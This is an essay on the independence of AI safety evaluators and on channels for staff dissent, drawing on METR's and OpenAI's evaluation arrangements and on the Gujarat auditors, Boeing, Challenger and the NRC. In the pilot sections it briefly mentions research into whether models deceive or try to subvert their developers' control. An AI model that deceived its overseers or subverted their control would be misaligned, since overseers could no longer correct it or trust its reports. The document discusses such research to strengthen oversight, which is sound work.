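*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR worked under an NDA, had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and did not have enough access for a proper evaluation. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. In June 2026, METR (2026) still worked under a standard NDA when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before posting its results.

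No AI company has given an outside evaluator the power to stop a release. The closest thing is OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI says can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. The public does not know when or why the committee made these requests.

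There is a good case for not giving private evaluators a formal veto. A research nonprofit has no more of a public mandate than a developer to decide how much risk people should bear, so that decision belongs with a government that can act on the evaluator's evidence. In June, Amazon's researchers could not withdraw Fable, but their findings reached officials who could. An evaluator that can examine a system and publish its findings may therefore have a large effect without a veto, provided someone with authority is listening.

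### METR's terms with four companies

METR obtained much better terms for a pilot project than it had in its early tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

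METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies "had no editorial control" over the public report, according to METR's summary, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. They received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

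METR listed the weaknesses of the arrangement. Any company could leave the pilot at any time before it approved the use of its information, without explanation and without the public knowing. If the company with the worst practices had left, readers might have taken a report on the others for a picture of the industry. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

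METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes that easier to believe. But a reader commenting on the report pointed out that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

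### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

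The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the nature of their access and the terms of their work. It also asked that AI companies not own or govern the evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. More than 200 researchers eventually signed the letter.

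OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. Both conditions are reasonable when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use, but they would mainly delay bad news when a finding is embarrassing and poses no such danger.

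By early October the promises had led to a dispute over contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

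The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether its training methods reward deception, and a full answer would have to describe those methods. A company can therefore have an honest reason to remove the passage that readers most need from an assessor's report.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both positions fall short of the letter's demand for full editorial control, and Anthropic's terms for new firms are the furthest from it.

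### What OpenAI's first pilots allow

The first detailed agreements in the dispute came in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the 16th, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo and Transluce have published terms that show what "editorial control" now means in practice.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

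Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said her team had skipped a monitoring check, for example, Apollo might establish this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears a claim that Apollo can't establish independently.

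Transluce is to spend six weeks from early December checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for further access, though Transluce will publicly report what OpenAI refuses. Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, so it would learn of a serious problem in an internal model even though the public would not.

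| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | The companies, through an NDA |
| Pilot with four companies, May 2026 | Top internal models and non-public records | METR, except for the companies' non-public information |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the post |
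| Apollo Research's pilot, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on employees' statements |
| Transluce's pilot, from December 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce, subject to redactions and with nothing on internal-only models |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent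 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published agreements support this objection.

The pilots' narrow scope may matter more than the limits on access. METR will begin with a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to start them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord. They may well do so, since the accord commits it to much less than Altman promised.

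### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership was announced in December 2025. The joint group appears to conflict with the open letter's condition about other significant business. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic may also be able to approve its reports. Anthropic is discussing separate pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

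An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on the industry in other ways. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is also taking no fee from OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to the evaluators' donors, many of whom have ties to the AI industry, and to people who move between the companies and the organisations that assess them.

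*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's independence standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Longer cooling-off periods and fuller disclosure would help with the employment problem but not with future access, which every evaluator needs to do its work.

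A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a harsh report raises the chance of losing future access by *d*, and that access is worth *V* to the evaluator. Suppose also that a softened report comes to light with probability *r* and that exposure would cost the evaluator *S*. An evaluator that considers only its own interests will report honestly when

*rS* > *dV*.

Suppose access is worth $2 million to an evaluator, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. If someone exposes a softened report one time in twenty, at a cost to the evaluator of $5 million, softening costs only $250,000 on average. Many evaluators care about the truth for its own sake and will report honestly anyway, but the arrangement gives them a financial reason not to. An experiment in India changed both the expected cost of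 honesty and the expected cost of softening.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The western Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

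Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new auditing system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians visited a random sample of sites soon after the auditors and repeated their readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the technicians'.

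Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing convenient numbers. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement cannot be explained by better auditors taking part.

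Emissions from factories under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those from the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of payment and the checking all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. In the formula, random assignment brings *d* close to zero because a harsh report no longer affects who gets the work. Repeat measurements raise *r*. If a checker would expose one softened report in five instead of one in twenty, softening would cost the evaluator in the earlier example $1 million, more than the $600,000 that an honest report would cost.

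### From hundreds of factories to a handful of companies

AI companies could easily fund a common pool. If six of the largest developers each paid $10 million a year, a sum they would hardly notice, the pool would raise $60 million a year. It would pay nonprofit and commercial evaluators on the same terms, so neither would have to depend on donors or on the company under review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend looking urgently for payment models of this kind in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

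Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, so if six companies each needed four evaluators, every member would have to work for two companies at once, which the developers want to forbid. The evaluators also have different skills, so a lottery might send specialists in interpreting a model's internals to test its defences against hackers. An independent body could instead assign suitable evaluators, with a limited right for the company to object on grounds such as security. This would remove the main source of harm, which is the company's present right to choose its evaluators.

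Checking evaluators' reports is a bigger problem. In Gujarat, technicians could measure smoke from the same chimney with the same method and compare the two numbers. AI evaluations have no settled method, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that much can be inferred from the results about behaviour outside the test. Two honest evaluators may reach different conclusions, so a mismatch doesn't prove that one of them softened its report. A second team could still rerun a sample of the tests to check whether the first reported its results accurately.

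The experiment also depended on a regulator that would act on bad readings. An accurate report about an AI company may change little if nobody with authority reads it, though customers and courts may respond. Gujarat's auditors had been falsifying simple measurements, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. They are more likely to narrow the scope of their evaluations or soften their wording, and repeating a measurement would not catch either problem.

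### Boeing's own inspectors

Aviation has gone in the opposite direction and let the manufacturer's employees do much of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft design, so it has long appointed company engineers to approve some parts on its behalf. The FAA used to select these engineers individually and deal with them directly. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

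When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees represented the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The arrangement had advantages, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone and American airlines had an excellent safety record during those years. But the engineers' pay and promotion depended on Boeing.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of the authorised staff who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who feel pressured may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true proportions could be lower, but Boeing still had a warning two years before the first crash.

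Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The House committee found that one of Boeing's authorised engineers had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the design went ahead. Several authorised staff also knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault, a delay that Boeing classed as potentially catastrophic.

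Delegation was only part of what went wrong. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff about the software. A company can mislead an outside evaluator in the same way if it controls what the evaluator sees.

Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020. The FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX. Congress required the FAA to approve the authorised engineers individually, gave them FAA advisers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. The FAA began letting Boeing do some of the final inspections again in 2025.

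Congress kept delegation but changed who approves the inspectors. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce has the reverse arrangement, since the company under review must approve each evaluator, although only to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Embedded evaluators have an advantage over Boeing's engineers because they don't work for the company they assess, but they could lose some of it by sharing an office for months with people whose goodwill they need. The NRC limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant for this reason, and AI companies could agree to a similar limit.

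### Registration, liability and compulsory tests

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to making private evaluators trustworthy. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to join a public state register before carrying out AI audits mandated by state law. It would also restrict auditors' financial and employment ties to the companies they audit and let people report auditors' misconduct to the state. The bill would not itself require any company to have an audit, so it would do little about the most capable models until another law required audits of them.

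SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would offer companies legal protection if they volunteered for scrutiny. As introduced, it would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw a body's licence if it lost its independence. A developer sued for injury or damage caused by a certified model could use the certificate as a defence. If a developer expects to pay $400 million in damages and certification would halve that, it should be willing to spend up to $200 million on audits and safeguards.

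This protection is a strong incentive, but victims would bear the losses if the certifier made a mistake. Developers would also look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that depended on their fees would have reason to be lenient. Gujarat's experience suggests that assigning certifiers to developers would matter more than licensing them. A narrower version might protect a developer only if the developer had disclosed everything relevant and the certifier had tested for the kind of harm that occurred.

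Compulsory testing would remove a company's choice about whether to take part. Amodei's June proposal and several bills in Congress would require tests before release, and their drafters have to decide what happens if the evaluator is late. Developers want a deadline, because an evaluator that never finishes would in effect ban the model. Critics object that if a model may ship once the deadline passes, it could be released untested because the evaluator is understaffed, and a developer could benefit from handing over its records slowly.

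Under American drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its target date. The second rule is safer for the public, but reviewers still face pressure to meet the date. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems, though agency officials disputed the data.

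A gate for AI models could combine the two defaults. Models well below the most capable level could ship if the evaluator missed its deadline. The most capable models would stay on hold while the evaluator got one short extension and, if it missed that too, was replaced. The time limit should start only when the evaluator confirms that it has the evidence it asked for. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one.

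### Handling a disputed finding

Even an independent evaluator with good access will sometimes be wrong, or reach a conclusion that the company cannot accept. The two sides need to agree on how to handle disputes before one arises, because by then the company will have a launch date to meet and the evaluator will have a reputation to defend. A workable procedure could take 30 days, starting when the evaluator sends the company its draft.

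The company would spend the first week proposing factual corrections, for example where the evaluator had miscounted its incidents or tested an outdated version of a model. It would have to supply evidence, and the evaluator would decide whether to make each change. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. Comments on emphasis and tone would not count as corrections. METR and Redwood did edit the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, although they say the edits removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what OpenAI had openly redacted.

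The report would include whatever the two sides still disputed after the first week. The company would write a reply of limited length, and the evaluator would publish it unedited alongside the finding. People could then compare the company's reasons with what happens later. Evaluators should also record disagreements among themselves, as METR did over Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

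Someone who works for neither the company nor the evaluator should judge redactions. The company would give a reason for each passage it wanted to remove, and this reviewer, with access to the full text, would decide whether publishing the passage would expose a real secret or help an attacker. If a passage were both secret and essential to the argument, the evaluator would publish the conclusion and say that it had withheld the evidence. The full version would go to the board and, if there is one, the regulator. Transluce can take disputes about redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is better than leaving them to the staff whose work is under review. But the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its members may share the company's wish to avoid embarrassment.

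The report would come out on the thirtieth day whether or not the company was satisfied. Details that could help attackers might come out later, as in software security, where Google's Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The general finding should not be delayed, because users and regulators may need to act on it while the repair is under way.

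If the evaluator had found a serious danger, the company would hold the model back during the 30 days. For smaller disputes the release could go ahead, since delaying a release over every disagreement would give developers a strong reason to keep evaluators out. In its reply the company would also have to say what it would change and by when, or why it would change nothing. The evaluator would check on that date whether the changes had been made.

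## Staff who disagree with a safety procedure

Once a company has promised an outside evaluator that it will change something, its engineers and managers have to make the change work. If they think the change is foolish, they can do it carelessly, and the company's leaders and the evaluator may not notice.

Staff may object to a safety procedure because they think it is unnecessary or because they think it is too weak, and both groups may cite the same evidence. Suppose an AI company spends four days testing each new model for biological risk, and thirty models in a row have passed. One engineer wants to drop the test because it never finds anything. Another suspects it would miss a dangerous model and wants a harder one. The thirty passes don't show who is right, because even if one model in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect test would still pass thirty in a row about three times in four.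 The company would learn more by running the test on a model it already knows is dangerous, such as one without its safeguards.

A company needs a single channel for both complaints because otherwise it may never connect them. If complaints about wasted time went to an operations manager and complaints about danger went to a safety team, neither would learn that both engineers doubted the same test. Staff would also start to see the safety channel as a place to accuse colleagues, and people who merely found a rule pointless would quietly work around it. This is part of what worries Karnofsky about staff who follow only the letter of unreasonable rules.

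While a company looks into a complaint about a safety rule, staff who think the rule is needless can reasonably keep following it, since another month of doing so wastes time. Staff who think the rule is too weak need a way to ask for a pause, because keeping it may let a dangerous model out.

### Imposing a checklist on surgeons

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a well-studied case of a safety procedure imposed on skilled staff. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three parts, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, and introduce themselves by name. Some surgeons thought the checklist was an insult to their competence.

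Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tried the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, in a study published in 2009. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 Ontario hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a programme that helped them introduce the checklist. In a 2017 paper, Haynes and colleagues compared the 14 hospitals that had completed the programme with 44 that had not.

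| Hospitals | How they came to use the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | Joined a research project | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | Provincial requirement | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| South Carolina, completed the programme | Volunteered | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| South Carolina, all others | Did not complete the programme | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The studies covered different kinds of operation, so their death rates aren't comparable, but the changes in those rates are. Deaths nearly halved in the first study. In Ontario they fell by an amount that chance could explain, and complications barely changed (from 3.86% to 3.82%). In South Carolina the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, then diverged by 22%.

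The results conflict less than they seem to. Urbach's figures were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a halving but do not rule out an improvement almost as large as South Carolina's. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were recording their work, so some of its improvement may have come from being observed.

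Another explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without carrying out the steps. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all their operations, but the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the study that it had probably often gone unused. In a 2012 study, Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. No team completed every item, and the average was four out of thirteen.

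Volunteering may matter because it selects hospitals whose leaders already want to improve. South Carolina's earlier trends are evidence against this but don't rule it out, because a hospital that finishes a long programme may have been about to improve anyway. Dante Conley and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by interviewing staff at five hospitals in Washington State. Staff took up the checklist where leaders explained why it mattered and showed them how to use it, but elsewhere they grew frustrated and eventually abandoned it, even under a hospital-wide mandate.

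Some clinicians who found the surgical checklist slow still wanted it used on themselves. When Haynes and colleagues surveyed staff at the eight hospitals, about 20% said it took a long time, but 93% would have wanted the team to use it if they were the patient, so at least one in eight held both opinions. An AI engineer might likewise resent a release gate at work and still want every other company to have one.

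The checklist studies suggest that ordering staff to use a checklist gets the forms filled in, but that leaders have to do more to change what staff do. An AI company could complete its release checklist for every model and still not know whether anyone had done the work. It would learn more from watching a few releases, as Levy's observers watched operations, than from the forms.

### How damaged seals became normal at NASA

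Levy's surgical teams skipped steps that were written on a list in front of them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a less visible process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts aboard. People may depart slightly from a standard, see that nothing goes wrong, and gradually treat the departure as the standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

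Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers expected hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They tested damaged rings, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later damage fell within that limit, so each safe return seemed to confirm that the limit was right.

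By 1985 most flights came back with some damage to the seals. On one flight that April, gas burned through a primary ring and reached its backup. NASA formally barred further launches, but a manager waived the bar before every flight that followed.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger until the booster joints had warmed to 53°F (12°C). That was the joint temperature on the coldest previous launch, when gas had escaped past a sealing ring. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their own engineers and recommended launching. Challenger broke up the next morning, 73 seconds into its flight.

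Vaughan concluded that the managers had not knowingly broken any rules. NASA's procedures called for objections to be backed by numbers, and the engineers had only a physical argument about cold rubber and data from a few flights that seemed to conflict. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later made the comparison that would have helped them. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. The engineers could speak, but they had only a few hours to prepare, and their listeners wanted proof that the launch was dangerous rather than proof that it was safe.

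Small departures can look just as reasonable at an AI company. After its first year under its safety framework, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the tasks in one of its tests, although an ambiguous clause might have required it to amend the policy first. It thought the new tasks were better, and it reworded the clause. Anthropic may well have been right, but Thiokol's engineers also had sound technical reasons for accepting the first damaged O-ring. Someone has to look at a series of such decisions together to see how far the standard has moved.

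### Measuring a safety culture

People often blame accidents like this on an organisation's safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that decide how much attention safety problems get. An international advisory group popularised the term after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They think organisations that build AI should study older disasters, in which people often knew of the hazard beforehand and did not act. They warn against constant rush, reluctance to hear bad news, and safety rituals that nobody connects to actual risk. They suggest giving safety staff senior posts and rewarding habitual critics.

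Investigators can use culture to explain almost any accident afterwards, because every large organisation tolerates some departures from its rules. To show that these departures cause accidents, researchers would also have to count them in organisations that had no accidents. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, they cannot explain why some companies have disasters and others don't. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is often cited as confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because NASA had grown used to foam striking the shuttle during launch, but investigators examined that case too because it ended badly.

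Surveys can measure whether staff think their managers take safety seriously, but they don't show whether these opinions affect injuries or result from them. Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many such studies in 2010 and found that past injuries predicted staff opinions better than staff opinions predicted injuries. People may think worse of a workplace after an accident.

Counting reports can mislead too. In 1996 Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found more recorded drug errors in those whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork highly. She concluded that nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes. An AI company that receives no internal complaints may be doing well, or its staff may be afraid to complain.

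An AI company could track a few measures that are harder to misread, such as how many exceptions to its release gate it grants per model, whether that number is rising, how many promised repairs are overdue, and how long staff wait for an answer after raising a concern. It could also occasionally plant a known fault in a test and see whether anyone reports it. If it chose these measures in advance and published them, outsiders could judge its safety culture before an accident. Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised engineers was a usable warning of this sort.

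### Dissent on the record

Employees of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can formally disagree with the agency's decisions by filing a differing professional opinion about a technical, legal or policy matter.

1. The employee tries to resolve the matter informally with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement that sets out the agency's position, the employee's own view, and what could go wrong if the agency does not change course.
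3. A programme manager checks that the matter qualifies. Complaints about pay or promotion, for example, do not.
4. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people with no part in the original decision. The employee proposes candidates for one of the places.
5. The panel interviews the employee, agrees a summary of the concerns, and sends its findings to the senior manager, who decides.
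6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top career official, and can ask the agency to publish the file at the end.

The agency's original decision normally stands while the employee argues against it through a process that requires a written answer. The employee has to follow the decision in the meantime, which comes close to the definition of acceptance. The experiments on fair procedure suggest that people value such a hearing even after a decision, though they value one beforehand more. The NRC has a separate process for objecting before a decision, which lets staff refuse to endorse a draft document and attach their reasons.

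Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both. Geologists had discovered a fault close to the plant in 2008. Peck argued that an earthquake there could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and that they should shut down until the operator showed that vital equipment would survive. He filed his differing opinion in July 2013. The panel disagreed, and an official rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant had kept running, Peck still worked for the agency, and the published file included both sides' reasoning.

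The procedure is also slow. Peck waited 14 months for a final answer, longer than many AI models stay on the market. An AI company would need a panel that reported within days, and a way to delay a release during the review if the dissenter had evidence of serious danger.

Another weakness is that the senior manager who rules on a dissent may be responsible for the office that made the original decision. In 2018 an internal NRC study reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed doing so had hurt their careers, and that fear of this kept others quiet.

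Dissent can also become a routine that changes nothing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Colleagues came to see them as the house critics, listened politely, felt that they had considered the other side, and discounted the predictable arguments. A company could treat recorded dissents the same way and cite their number as proof of its openness. To guard against this, it could publish how often dissents had changed decisions and describe cases where later events showed that the dissenter was right.

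### Reporting channels at AI companies

Under Anthropic's current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the rules, approves releases together with other leaders, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles reports that staff have broken the policy. An employee might reasonably hesitate to report a doubtful release to someone who had approved it.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic sent anonymous reports to this officer. Under the current one, it must also let staff send reports to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and to a board member if the complaint is about the officer's own conduct. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and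 may tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who do not want to accuse anyone.

These provisions deal with breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks that Anthropic is following the policy correctly, but that the policy is too weak or wasteful, has nothing to report. The nearest equivalent to the NRC's programme is that staff can comment on drafts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to send their comments to its chief executive and the officer before they decide, and to the board and trustees afterwards. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, so they can object if the public version hides too much. But the policy does not entitle a dissenter to a panel, an appeal or a written answer.

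OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Earlier that year, reporters had revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms. Its staff can now report concerns through a hotline, anonymously or by name, and the policy forbids retaliation. The policy mainly covers misconduct and breaches of law or policy, so it has the same gap as Anthropic's.

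In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven of them had disclosed about their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had published its full policy. xAI had answered all 16 of the institute's questions, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published parts of theirs. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had disclosed nothing. Staff and outsiders can use a published policy to check whether a company does what it promised, but they can't tell from it whether anyone is willing to report a concern.

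Companies' safety frameworks contain little about who may challenge a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practices in aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The governance section covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75%, the widest such gap in the assessment.

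Two of the governance results bear on dissent. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which gives staff someone to approach outside their own chain of command. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap is so wide because companies could copy governance from older industries but still have to invent parts of the risk analysis.

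The scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a company with good habits and a vague framework would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. But staff depend on what the company has written down to know whom to ask and what answer they are entitled to.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 backs internal reporting channels with legal duties. A developer may not punish certain employees for disclosing information, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate. An employee who shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal can win unless the company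 proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. The updates matter because someone who hears nothing is likely to assume nobody has acted, and to give up or go to a journalist.

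These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a skipped test may not be covered, though an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law. Neither law does much for an employee with an ordinary professional disagreement, such as thinking that a lawful test is badly designed. That employee usually cannot point to a breach or a specific danger, and has to rely on the company's goodwill.

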